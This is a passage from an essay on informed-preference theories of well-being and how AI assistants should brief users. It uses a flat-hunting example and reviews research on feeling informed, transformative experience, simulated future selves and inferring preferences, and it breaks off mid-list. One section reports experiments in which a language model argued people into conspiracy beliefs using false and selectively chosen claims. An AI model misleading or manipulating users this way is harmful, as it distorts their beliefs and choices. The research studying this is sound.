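Only Mara can supply the two values. She can then use the formula to find which flat fits them, and reject the result if it looks wrong to her. But someone chose to include cost and travel time and leave out noise, so the exercise still has the problem of selection. People who follow the formula will also tend to make choices that match the weights they have just given, which may partly explain the method's success.

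### Feeling informed

A developer can't reliably avoid these difficulties by asking Mara whether she feels well informed, because people can feel just as well informed after a one-sided or false briefing. The Cochrane review does give this approach some support, since decision aids improved patients' knowledge and also reduced their sense of being uninformed by about 10 points.

Gehlbach and colleagues asked their participants whether the article about the school gave them enough relevant and trustworthy information. People who had read half of the arguments gave the same average rating as those who had read all of them. They felt just as competent to decide and were more confident in their recommendation (71 out of 100, compared with 65). Those who went on to read the missing arguments became less confident. People have difficulty noticing that a fact is missing if nothing in the briefing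 suggests that it exists.

Help may also work without making people feel clearer about their values. Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, tested an exercise that estimates a person's priorities from a series of trade-offs. Patients' choices fitted their values better, but the patients did not feel clearer about those values.

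The most worrying evidence comes from people whom an AI system deliberately misled. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a language model that argued either for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it.

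Afterward, participants rated on a ten-point scale how much the AI had told them that they had not heard before. Those it had argued into believing the conspiracy gave it 6.15, and those it had argued out of believing it gave it 5.14. The first group also rated the AI's arguments as stronger and found it more collaborative, while both groups thought it about equally unbiased. Yet 26.5% of the checkable claims it made in favor of conspiracies were plainly false, compared with 11.8% of those it made against them.

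The participants may have been right that they were hearing more new information, since claims the model had just invented would be new to them. But a developer who used those ratings to choose the better briefing would have picked the one with more falsehoods. Feeling informed would be good evidence of being informed only if people felt it more often after accurate briefings than after misleading ones.

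In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told an ordinary version of GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of plainly false claims in favor of conspiracies fell to 5.9%, from 22.8% without that instruction. The model became much less persuasive, but belief in the conspiracies still rose by 4.55 points. Some of this increase may be due to the remaining false claims, and the rest to accurate facts that the model selected to support a conclusion that was usually false. In fact-checking, 91% of the conspiracy theories that participants named were classed as false. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but the instruction to tell the truth did not prevent the model from misleading people.

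In the first experiment, people who had come to believe more strongly in a conspiracy had a second conversation, in which the AI corrected its earlier false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its original level. They received this correction only because the researchers knew that the first conversation was misleading and told them so.

A developer could ask Mara what B costs with heating or how long the journey from C takes, instead of asking how informed she feels. Fumagalli mentions that economists already use such factual questions to check whether people understand a choice. Her answers would show whether she has taken in the briefing. To find out whether the briefing was adequate, the developer would have to look at what it left out.

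### Which facts an assistant may select

An assistant can legitimately supply a fact that bears on something the user has already said she wants. The £140 for heating is such a fact, and Mara can check it against the listing. If the question has an independent answer, the assistant should show her the evidence before, or instead of, offering a verdict. The developer should test whether this help makes people more accurate, including when the assistant is wrong.

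If Mara's aims leave open which facts matter most, the assistant must select facts by a rule that does not depend on which flat comes out ahead. One test is whether the assistant would have mentioned the same kind of fact if that fact had favored the other flat. An assistant that mentions the noise outside B but would have kept quiet about noise outside C is arguing for C. Fixing the topics beforehand helps prevent this, and Mara can choose some of them herself. In one more line, the assistant can also list the topics it has left out, such as repairs and the length of the lease, which gives her a reason to ask for more.

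People who produce decision aids have developed standards for similar problems. *The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration* (Stacey and Volk, 2021) lists balanced information and disclosure of conflicts of interest among the core areas of these standards. Disclosure would matter to Mara if the company that runs her assistant earned a commission on flat C. Even if everything the assistant told her about C were true, she would have good reason to ask what it had left out.

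The assistant should not select facts for their effect on Mara's verdict, even if C would suit her better. Doing so may wrong her, and it makes her verdict useless as evidence because her choice only repeats the assistant's opinion.

A developer with many users can check for this by giving similar people different accurate briefings, in different orders, and seeing whether their verdicts differ. Fumagalli describes a principle from Bernheim and Antonio Rangel that suggests how to interpret the results. They count one option as unambiguously better than another only if people never choose the other when both are available. If a person's choices vary with features of the situation that don't affect her welfare, such as the order of the options, it is indeterminate which option is better for her, unless some of the choices are demonstrable mistakes. By this standard, Mara's preference for B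 over A stands, because her choice of A rested on a mistake about its cost. If her choice between B and C changes with the order of the same three facts, the developer has not found out which she prefers.

If Mara's choice changes when the assistant adds the bar to the briefing, it is less clear what to conclude, because noise may well affect her welfare. The assistant should be free to mention the bar even though she never asked about noise, as long as it says that this goes beyond her request. Mara may still be unsure what to do with the fact, because she may have no idea whether she could sleep through noise that lasts until two in the morning.

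## Conveying what an option would be like

Mara knows that the bar under flat B is noisy until two in the morning, but she has never lived above a bar, so she can still have no idea what the nights would be like. Most theories that appeal to a fully informed person require that person to know what an option would be like as well as the facts about it. Mill's judges have experienced both of the pleasures they compare, Sidgwick's forecast is emotional as well as intellectual, and Railton's advisor is vividly informed.

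The theories require this because people's preferences depend on how they picture an option, and a true belief may not change that picture. Sidgwick's drinker already believes that the champagne will make him ill. Sobel could read everything ever written about pineapple and still not want any. If Mara's informed preference must be for the flat as it really is, and living there includes lying awake, then a list of facts leaves out what lying awake there would be like.

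In the 1990s, critics of full-information theories attacked this requirement more than any other. Learning what the rent is barely changes Mara, but having an experience can change her, and the theories require one person to be acquainted with every life she might lead. Don Loeb objected in 1995 that it would take lifetimes to learn enough. Sobel and Connie Rosati argued that even unlimited time would not help.

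### Living every life before choosing one

Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), asked how S+, the fully informed version of S, could find out what each of S's possible lives would be like. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. S+ can rank S's possible lives only if she knows what it would be like for S to live each of them.
2. For some lives, no report can tell her this, so she has to live them herself.
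3. If she lives them one after another and remembers them all, the earlier lives change how the later ones feel. After a hundred kisses, she cannot find out what a first kiss is like.
4. If she forgets each life before the next begins, every life can feel as it would to S. But she has to get her memories back before she can compare them.
5. The person who then compares the lives has a perspective that S would not have had in any of them. Remembering a life from that perspective may be very different from living it.
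6. So we cannot assume that her ranking gets the lives right.

Suppose Mara+ spends ten years as a nurse and forgets them, spends ten years as a carpenter and forgets those, and then recovers both sets of memories. As a carpenter, she was content with her workshop and had no memory of sitting with dying patients. Now that she remembers those patients, the workshop may seem trivial to her. Or the wards may seem unbearable because she remembers how quiet the workshop was. Either reaction would differ from how that life felt to her at the time.

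Sobel adds that recovering memories of so many lives at once might drive S+ mad. She might also decide that S would be better off dead, because any ordinary life would seem so limited beside the best ones she remembered. Some readers reply that an ideal judge need not have these human weaknesses. But the more she differs from S in how she remembers, compares and copes, the less reason we have to treat her preferences as a guide to what is good for S.

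The claim that reports fall short is easiest to accept for sensations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* illustrates it with Frank Jackson's thought experiment about a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She may know all the physics of color and still not know what it is like to see red. The claim is less obvious when the listener has had similar experiences. Neighbors' parties have kept Mara awake, so she learns a good deal if the assistant tells her that the bar sounds much like those parties.

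### Different pictures and different people

J. David Velleman raised another difficulty in 1988, in a paper on Brandt, who wanted people to confront their desires with information as vividly as possible. Velleman pointed out that we can represent the same facts in many ways, and that people's desires respond to the representation as well as the facts. An assistant could convey the noise under flat B with a decibel reading, a recording or a former tenant's account of a bad week. All three might be accurate, and Mara might take the flat after the first and refuse it after the third.

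Telling the assistant to choose the most vivid version would not help. A recording that Mara plays through headphones at noon is vivid, but it may sound much worse than the same noise coming through a floor, or much better than it would at one in the morning. So even when the facts to include are fixed, the assistant still has to choose how to present them.

Rosati's objection concerns the person who takes in the information. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, contrasts two choices. A person choosing between licorice and peach ice cream can taste both without changing character, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of "resolute obtuseness" means deciding which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. Normally a person can fully appreciate either life only if she already has the character that goes with it. To appreciate both, an advisor would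 have to change character so completely from one to the other that she would have no settled personality on which to base a preference.

Norlin thinks Rosati has shown only that such an advisor is very hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. That seems right, but an AI assistant has to advise Mara as she is now. Mara could appreciate life in any of the three flats without becoming someone else. But if she considers leaving her job to train as a nurse, Rosati's problem becomes practical, because the patience that makes nursing rewarding may come from doing it.

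### Judging future experiences by present values

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has proposed that AI systems work out what people would want if they knew more, replied to Sobel that an AI system could model the experiences a person would have and evaluate them by her present values, so the judge need not take on the outlook of each life. If Yudkowsky took heroin, he would come to think it was an excellent idea. He wants the model to include that fact, but he does not want the addict's craving to count as a reason to give him the drug.

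This proposal removes the problem of sequence, since nobody lives the lives in order, and it also removes the amnesia. Sidgwick had a similar aim when he let the man judge the contented pig's life before sinking into it. But the proposal requires a model that accurately represents experiences to a judge who does not have them, and Yudkowsky admitted he did not know how to build one.

Yudkowsky's approach also gives a great deal of authority to a person's present attitudes. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* argues instead that what counts is how you feel about a life while you are leading it. The heroin case supports Yudkowsky. But if a man finds gardening ridiculous, takes it up for his health and loves it for 30 years, his early contempt seems a poor measure of how good those years were for him.

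Yudkowsky's answer is better for a developer who wants to know what Mara intends, because her intentions are the ones she has now. If the developer wants to know what would be good for her, her later feelings matter as well as her present values.

A more modest reply drops the requirement of perfect acquaintance. Norlin observes that Rosati's arguments apply only if "full information" means everything there is to know about the options. If it means everything the person herself is capable of knowing, Rosati might even accept the theory. *Phenomenal Well-Being* (Campbell 2006) adapts Railton's model to a narrower task, ranking a person's possible lives only by how they feel from the inside. Campbell accepts that the ranking may be imprecise, as everyday comparisons of ice cream are.

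This reply works well against Sobel, whose argument shows that S+ could make mistakes but not that her judgment would be worthless. It also suits an assistant, since Mara needs to know roughly whether she would sleep, not what every possible night above the bar would be like.

Campbell also describes a case that shows why acquaintance cannot replace facts. Jackie thinks her life is a great success, above all because of her marriage, and doesn't know that her husband has been having an affair with her sister for years. Someone who could feel exactly what Jackie feels would be as pleased with the marriage as she is and would still not know about the affair.

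### Transformative experience

L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) extended these problems from ideal judges to ordinary decisions. For Paul, an experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what something is like and she could not have learned this any other way. It is personally transformative if it changes her core preferences, goals or outlook.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* gives Paul's example of durian, a fruit. Other people can tell you that it smells like dead rats, or that everyone either loves or despises it, but you still do not know how it tastes or how you will value it. When you try durian, you learn what it tastes like but are otherwise unchanged. In Paul's main example, having a child, a new parent learns what parenthood is like and also comes to care about different things.

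This creates a problem for the usual model of rational choice, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. If Mara is thinking of becoming a nurse, and for simplicity she will either thrive or burn out, the calculation is:

expected value of nursing = p × V(thriving) + (1 − p) × V(burning out)

where p is the probability that she thrives and V is the value of an outcome to her. She can estimate p from surveys of nurses. But on Paul's view she cannot fill in V, because V depends largely on what the work would be like for her. And if the work changes her values, she will need to decide whether to use the V she has now or the V she would have later.

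Many philosophers think that people know more about such experiences than Paul allows. Elizabeth Harman says that someone who has helped raise a much younger sibling has some evidence of what parenthood is like. Amy Kind argues that imagination comes in degrees, so a person can work up from babysitting to imagining having a child of her own. Paul replies to Harman that if the earlier experience was similar enough, then it was the transformative one. This reply is consistent, but it makes the problem depend on the person's history. Mara, for example, may know quite well what nursing is like if she spent two years looking after her grandmother. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that these replies to Paul are weakest when someone gains or loses a sense such as sight or hearing, because she may have experienced nothing close enough.

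Nomy Arpaly blames poor imagination for much of the difficulty. Few people, for example, have considered that coffee would be cold by the time it reached a giraffe's stomach. Families also sometimes disbelieve a depressed relative's reports because they are too sure they can picture what depression is like. If Arpaly is right, an assistant can do a great deal with words, by pointing out details Mara hasn't thought of and warning her when she is dismissing what nurses say.

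Another response is that people can know how good an experience will be without knowing what it will be like. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience they cannot describe. It seems rational to look. Paul answers that anyone who looks because others had a good experience is relying on the values those people assigned to it, not on what the experience is like. Paul (2019) says that telling a woman she will be happier as a mother does not tell her what being a mother will be like.

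The mystery box example is a good answer to the charge of irrationality. Mara could sensibly become a nurse because people like her usually enjoy it. But a developer could not say that the assistant had shown her what nursing is like and that she had turned out to want it, because she would have chosen based on other people's reactions.

Those reactions are also hard to apply to one person. Sarah Moss supposes that half of all people who give birth describe the experience as miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who doesn't yet know whether she will have an epidural cannot simply assume that she has a 50% chance of finding birth miraculous. An assistant with many detailed reports could help by finding people who resemble the user, although it may not know which resemblances matter.

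Richard Pettigrew addresses the change in values. His theory gives weight to what a person values at each stage of her life, and recommends the option with the highest weighted total. In a simplified form:

value of an option = (w₁ × value to past self) + (w₂ × value to present self) + (w₃ × value to future self)

Paul objects that this treats a person's future self like somebody else and assumes we can put the values of such different selves on one scale. If an assistant used the formula, someone would also have to set the weights. A high weight on the future self favors nursing if most nurses come to love the work, however little Mara cares about it today.

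Paul suggests that a person can choose a transformative experience for the sake of revelation, to find out what it is like and who she will become. *Choosing to be changed* argues that revelation is problematic as the sole basis for such a choice. Revelation also gives Mara little help in choosing between nursing and carpentry, since either would reveal something new.

### Talking to a simulated future self

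AI systems can now offer something between a report and an experience. Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues (2024) built *Future You*, a chatbot that plays the user at age 60. The user first answers questions about her past, the people who matter to her, and the career, finances and family life she hopes to have. GPT-3.5 then turns the answers into a backstory of "future memories". The system also ages her photograph to give the character a face.

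The final sample contained 344 people aged 18 to 30. The researchers had randomly assigned them to four groups, all of which answered surveys before and after. One group talked to their future self for 10 to 30 minutes, one completed the life questionnaire without the conversation, one talked to a generic chatbot, and one only answered the surveys. The table shows average changes on seven-point scales. Future self-continuity is how connected a person feels to her future self. Vividness, one of its components, is how vividly she can imagine that self.

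| Group | People | Anxiety | Future self-continuity | Vividness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future You | 73 | −0.68 | +0.42 | +0.47 |
| Questionnaire only | 76 | −0.04 | +0.22 | +0.33 |
| Generic chatbot | 103 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.15 |
| Surveys only | 92 | +0.21 | 0.00 | +0.10 |

People who talked with a simulated future self felt more connected to their future selves than any other group did. Their anxiety fell significantly more than that of the questionnaire and survey groups, but the difference from the generic chatbot group was only marginally significant (p = 0.059). Pataranutaporn and colleagues report no significant difference in vividness between the conversation and the questionnaire alone, so thinking about the questions may account for much of the gain in vividness. The conversation had no significant effect on self-reflection or insight.

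All these results measure the effect on the person. The researchers did not test the forecast's accuracy, and nobody could compare it with the participants' actual lives for another 30 years or more. The design gives little reason to expect accuracy. The instructions told the model that the user had succeeded in her chosen career and gave it her hopes to work from. In the researchers' example, someone who wants to teach biology meets a retired teacher who once helped a struggling student pass the class. The character also mentions that the future may turn out differently, and it can draw on a low point that the user reported from her own past. But the model would have to invent any bad years in the decades still to come.

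In Sobel's example, a woman wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible. A system that worked from her hopes would probably introduce her to a simulated older self who had married him and was happy. This would make her false picture of the marriage much more vivid without correcting it.

Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, went on to test whether such characters change decisions. They recruited 192 people aged 18 to 28, each facing a real choice between two options, such as medical school or law school. Participants either thought the decision over alone or spoke for at least seven minutes with animated older versions of themselves who had taken one or more of the paths and who used the participants' own cloned voices. The researchers designed every character to show its path turning out well.

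Among people who met a single character, 18.4% (only seven of 38) switched to their first option if the character had taken it, and 15.4% switched to their second if the character had taken that one, compared with 8.1% and 5.3% of the control group. Neither difference is significant at the 0.05 level (p = 0.068 and p = 0.054), though Poonsiriwong and colleagues call both significant in their abstract. The evidence is stronger for meeting both characters. Of the people who did, 34.2% changed their choice in either direction, compared with 10.8% of the control group (p = 0.015).

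Another group also met a character who had taken a third path, which the system had devised from their goals and values. Eight of those 40 people chose it, while one of the 37 people in the control group moved to an option outside their original two. The difference is partly because nobody had suggested a third option to the control group. A user may well be glad that an assistant thought of something she had missed. *Letters from Future Self* (2025) describes a similar benefit for young people who get stuck in their existing thoughts about a career. But like David's festival, a path the user had never considered was not part of her original intention.

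Poonsiriwong and colleagues asked people how accurate the characters seemed, which again measures an impression. Participants most valued the characters' accounts of achievements and reasoned assessments of the life (rated 5.85 out of 7), and least valued their emotions and everyday feelings (5.01). People seem to have valued the conversations more for arguments than for a sense of what daily life would be like.

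*Future You* (Albrecht, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a later experiment with the same main title, compared three versions (text, voice and an animated character) with a neutral chatbot among 92 people. All three strengthened people's connection to their future selves, with no significant differences between them. The effect tended to be larger for people who found the conversation more persuasive (r = 0.39). The format did seem to influence what people talked about. Text conversations dealt mostly with careers, while voice and animation led to more reflection on life in general, which is roughly what Velleman would have expected.

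To test accuracy, researchers could study people who are about to start nursing. Some would talk to a simulated nurse, some would read a leaflet and some would spend a day on a ward. All would predict how they would feel during an ordinary week, and a year later the researchers would compare these predictions with how they actually felt. The comparison would show whether the simulation improved people's predictions or only made them more confident.

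### Checking code and choosing a career

A reviewer who has to decide whether a program deletes the wrong files needs to know which files it deletes, not what it would be like to lose them. An assistant can show her the faulty line or run a test, and none of the objections from Sobel, Rosati or Paul gives her a reason to doubt her verdict. A vivid story about somebody's lost photographs could make her verdict worse if it led her to spend an hour on a rare fault and miss a common one. She does need experience to judge how the program feels to use, but she can get it by using the program for a few minutes.

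Mara's choice of flat is harder, though she can easily sample what living there would be like. The most useful thing the assistant can do about the bar is to suggest that she visit B late on a Friday, or ask the landlord whether she could stay a night. She won't learn from one night how she would feel after six months, but she will learn more than she would from any description.

Firsthand acquaintance matters a great deal in choosing a career, but chances to try one out are hard to arrange. The assistant can help Mara set up a few shifts on a ward and find nurses who were like her when they started, including some who left. If it simulates a future self, it should draw on what nurses report and not just on her hopes, show her a bad year as well as a good one, and tell her plainly that the character is fictional. Even then, the assistant will have decided whose experience stands in for hers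 and which parts of a working life she hears about.

A developer should therefore treat her answer as provisional. If she says after such a conversation that she wants to be a nurse, she has responded to a particular picture of nursing. Her first months on the ward may show her whether that picture was accurate, but by then the work may also have changed what she wants.

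## Correcting reasoning and inconsistent preferences

A user can have the right facts and an accurate picture of her options and still reason badly. Harsanyi's true preferences therefore require careful logic as well as information, and Railton's advisor makes no cognitive errors. An assistant can help more modestly by checking how a user got from what she knows to her verdict, but it may mistake one of her preferences for an error in reasoning.

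### Slips and biases

Suppose Mara knows that flat A costs £1,150 a month plus £140 for heating, but adds them up as £1,190 and approves A as the cheapest. If the assistant shows her the sum, she will see the mistake at once. She already accepts the rules of addition and wanted the right total, so the assistant doesn't have to change anything she cares about. The same is true of a user who misreads a lease as allowing pets when it forbids them.

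It is harder to say that someone has made a mistake when an outsider finds a pattern in her verdicts and calls it a bias. Shah and colleagues list several biases that may affect raters, such as favoring whatever they saw first or last, agreeing too readily, thinking too well of themselves, preferring answers that match their own beliefs, avoiding risks and neglecting the distant future. Few people would defend choosing an answer because it came first, but many would defend their caution. For example, a tenant who pays a little extra for a fixed rent may be doing what she intends.

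Reward models' well-known bias toward long answers could come from a mistake or a preference. Shah and colleagues suggest that raters may value informative answers, which tend to be longer, while the reward model learns to reward the length itself. In that case, the raters' verdicts need no correction. Tired raters may also fall back on "longer is better", a rule they would probably disown. If people just like longer answers, it is unclear that anyone has made an error.

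A developer can test some of these explanations. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave AI judges a complete answer alongside either a padded version or a truncated one. A judge that responds only to length should choose the padded version, while one that responds to quality should not. Llama tended to favor the padded version (+0.44, where zero means no preference), and Claude slightly favored the complete answer (−0.12). Both usually preferred the complete answer to the truncated one. The same test could show whether human raters respond to length or to quality, but a rater who chose the padded version might just enjoy a leisurely style.

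The user's purpose can settle whether preferring a longer answer is a mistake. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the winning answers in clinical comparisons were systematically longer without being better on the qualities that matter for safety. Someone who asks about chest pain wants safe advice, so choosing an answer for its length would be a mistake by her own standards. A parent who asks for a bedtime story may well want a long one.

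Even a developer who is right to treat length as an error can make things worse by correcting it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model with a penalty for long answers. Its answers became shorter, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. Training without the penalty did not have these effects. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction, an overcorrection and a shift to another bias can all look the same on a fixed set of test answers, even to someone who knows the true quality of each answer. To tell them apart, the developer has to examine the newly trained model's own answers and measure features other than length.

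### Three ways to repair a circular preference

Inconsistency looks like an error that an assistant could find without any view about what Mara should want. Suppose A is the largest flat, and she compares the three flats two at a time. She prefers A to B because it has more space, B to C because it is £40 cheaper, and C to A because it is eight minutes closer to work. If ≻ means "she prefers", her preferences run in a circle:

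A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A

This violates transitivity and could cost her money. If she started with flat A, she would pay a little to swap it for C, pay again to swap C for B, and pay again to swap B for A, which would leave her with the same flat and less money.

If she gives up any one of her three judgments, the other two put the flats in a consistent order.

| Judgment she gives up | Resulting order | Flat she takes |
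|---|---|---|
| A over B, for space | B, C, A | B |
| B over C, for price | C, A, B | C |
| C over A, for the commute | A, B, C | A |

Each repair puts a different flat first. There are six ways to rank three flats without ties, and the other three would overturn two of Mara's judgments instead of one. A rule of changing as few judgments as possible therefore excludes those three, but gives no reason to prefer one repair over another. Mara could also conclude that some of the flats are equally good, or that she cannot compare them.

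The assistant can ask which judgment she is least sure of, or how much the extra space is worth to her. Her answer would give it new information about what she wants, which it could not get from the demand for consistency. But if it drops her judgment about price because most tenants regret a long commute, it has chosen C for her.

Fumagalli cites experiments in which people find transitivity compelling and are willing to revise their choices once they notice a violation. Mara may therefore agree that she has made a mistake, but she still won't know which preference to change. Fumagalli also mentions methods that reconstruct a person's preferences from her transitive choices. If Mara ranks a fourth flat below the other three, she can keep that judgment however she resolves the inconsistency. But her preferences among A, B and C form a complete circle, so they have no consistent part from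 which to rank those three flats.

### Preference purification and the inner rational agent

Welfare economists face the same problem on a larger scale. They traditionally inferred what people want from what they choose and assumed those choices were consistent, but psychologists have shown that they often are not. Many economists responded by trying to recover consistent preferences from inconsistent choices, an approach critics call preference purification.

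Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, describes one way to correct inconsistent preferences. Han Bleichrodt and colleagues began with prospect theory, according to which people feel losses more strongly than gains and give some probabilities too much or too little weight. They used the theory to estimate a person's values from her choices. They then treated both effects as biases, removed them, and used what remained to measure her welfare.

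Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticize this kind of method for assuming an inner rational agent. Sugden later developed the objection in a book, where Thoma finds two separate arguments, one of them about psychology. Shoppers are more likely to choose food at eye level, and hungry people choose richer food even when choosing for a later date. Sugden explains such effects by attention, since the context makes some features of an option stand out. If a shopper takes cake when the cake is at eye level and fruit when the fruit is, attention explains both choices equally well, so assuming an inner agent who wanted the fruit all along adds nothing to the explanation.

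Sugden also argues that even a perfect reasoner might choose differently in different contexts. If she cares about taste, health and cost but has no settled view about how to trade them off, she can choose cake today and fruit tomorrow without making an error. Mara's circular preferences fit this description, because she thinks about space in one comparison, price in another and the commute in the third.

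Even if informed-preference theories need no inner agent, as Fumagalli argues, critics doubt that anyone could work out which preferences meet the theories' conditions, because conflicting preferences can usually be reconciled in several ways. Fumagalli responds that economists can draw on other evidence, such as eye-tracking data that show which options a person looked at, and that ambiguous evidence can still narrow down what the person's informed preferences could be. Suppose Mara would pay £25 a month for C's shorter commute when the assistant describes it one way and £60 when the assistant describes it another. The assistant cannot tell whether the commute is worth £40 to her, but it can be fairly confident that she would pay £20 and refuse to pay £70.

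### Bernheim and Rangel's criterion

Bernheim and Rangel's criterion of unambiguous choice also allows for questions the evidence cannot settle. Once we set aside demonstrable mistakes, such as Mara's wrong sum, the criterion counts one flat as better for her than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available.

Suppose Mara makes the three circular choices and then, when she sees all the flats together, picks C. She never takes A when she could have C, so C is unambiguously better than A. She never takes B when she could have A, so A is unambiguously better than B. But she chose B over C as a pair and C over B when A was also available, so it is indeterminate which of those two is better for her. The method breaks the circle by leaving that comparison open, without declaring any of her judgments false.

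The result can be fragile. If she picks B from the same three flats whenever B comes first on the list, the only verdict left is that C is better than A. Bernheim concedes that the method may reveal little about people whose choices are inconsistent throughout.

Sugden counts Bernheim and Rangel among the purifiers, because they still rely on whatever part of a person's choices does not vary with context. Thoma defends them, but first presents a dilemma for anyone who appeals to hidden preferences. If these are actual states of mind, then people act against their own better judgment every time they choose inconsistently, which is hard to believe. If they are only what a person would prefer under better conditions, we may learn little from them about what she wants now.

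Thoma's solution is to stop treating preferences as basic. People begin with desires about features, such as space, low cost and a short commute, and form a preference between whole options only when they have to choose. When Mara approves A because of an arithmetic error, she makes a mistake relative to her own desire for a low cost. When her choices vary without such a mistake, her desires are not precise enough to determine a choice between the options. An assistant that "corrects" her in that case would impose a precision that her desires lack.

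This explains well why an assistant should treat the wrong sum and the circle differently. Thoma still worries that the approach permits "means paternalism", overriding a person's choice of means to serve that person's own ends. If we defer to people who are wrong about what is ultimately good for them, it isn't obvious why we should stop deferring when they choose the wrong means. An assistant can largely avoid the problem by showing Mara the sum and letting her choose again. It would override her if it recorded B as her verdict without asking.

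### Many goals and flaws fit the same behavior

To apply Thoma's view, an assistant needs to know Mara's underlying desires. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that, without further assumptions, an AI system cannot learn both a person's desires and their errors by watching them, no matter how long it watches.

They represent a person's goals by a reward function R, which scores every action in every situation. A planner p turns those goals into behavior and contains all of her biases as well as her good reasoning. Her policy π is what she does in each situation. A planner and a reward function together explain her behavior if:

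p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the system already has a perfect description of the person's policy, π, so further observation cannot help. Even then, behavior alone cannot rule out any goals, because a planner could ignore whatever goals it is given and output π anyway.

We would normally deal with this by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. By this measure, three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be.

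| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs π whatever the goals are | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does, including her wrong sum |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always does the thing she most wants to avoid |

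The proof starts from the simplest pair that fits her behavior, whatever it is. Applying its planner to its reward function gives π, and a few more lines of code turn π into any of the three absurd pairs. If K is the length of the shortest program and c is a small constant, then:

K(absurd pair) ≤ K(simplest pair that fits) + c

A sensible account of Mara would also have to specify where she goes wrong and by how much. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that this makes it more complex than the absurd accounts. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of this bias would have to explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

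Even if a system somehow excluded the three absurd pairs, it would face another problem. One can start with a sensible explanation of Mara and reverse both her goals and the way she pursues them, so that she wants high rents and long commutes but is systematically bad at getting them. This reversed explanation fits her behavior equally well and is about as simple. One could design a programming language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest, but only by building that answer into the language.

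### Assumptions that would settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs what they call normative assumptions about which goals are plausible and what counts as reasoning well. People make such assumptions about each other all the time. In one of their examples, Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game, and either of two opposite goals could explain why. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confident play, that he has the better hand.

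We could tell whether she wants money or love if we knew what her thoughts referred to and could see whether she decided by studying the cards or by studying Bob. We could also watch her play other games, but then we would be relying on assumptions about how people usually pursue money and love.

Researchers often assume that people choose better options more often and make errors at random. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that a version of this assumption can provide guarantees about how accurately a system infers someone's goals, but notes that the assumption ignores the limits of human reasoning. If Mara forgets the heating every time, a system built on this assumption will tend to infer that she doesn't mind paying for it.

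Another approach is to treat the goal as known. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that behavior alone does not determine a person's rewards, beliefs and concern for the future. But if we can assume, for example, that a player who is serving wants to win the game, we can learn about her beliefs from how she plays. Similarly, because Mara has asked for the cheapest flat, the assistant can identify her wrong sum as an error without inferring her goals from her choices.

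Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider a user who learns from experience which options work. Suppose she recognizes 90% of good answers as good but also mistakes 30% of bad answers for good ones. If half of a system's answers are good, she will think that 60% are:

(0.9 × 0.5) + (0.3 × 0.5) = 0.6

She will behave exactly like an unbiased user who has the same starting beliefs and whose system gives good answers 60% of the time. An observer who sees only her actions can only guess which user she is. The observer in this proof cannot check the answers, but a developer with an answer key could, and could therefore tell the two users apart.

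Biechy and colleagues also show that an observer can detect confirmation bias, which leads people to discount bad results from an option they already trust. If the observer makes that option fail repeatedly, a biased user keeps choosing it after an unbiased user would have stopped. This test can miss a bias that does not depend on the user's beliefs, such as one that only makes her overlook some good answers. It also requires the developer to deliberately give people bad results, which would be hard to justify when someone is choosing a home.

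### Preferences as evidence of values

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) recommend assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, an idea known as resource rationality. On this view, Mara overlooked the heating because checking every cost takes effort, and decisions she made after longer thought would be better evidence of what she wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, but it would do so by adding the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann said was necessary.

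Their larger proposal is to treat preferences as evidence of the values and reasons behind them. They divide a decision into three stages:

1. **Evaluate:** Mara judges each flat separately for space, cost and convenience.
2. **Commensurate:** she weighs these judgments against each other and puts the flats in an overall order, as far as she can.
3. **Decide:** she chooses on the basis of that order.

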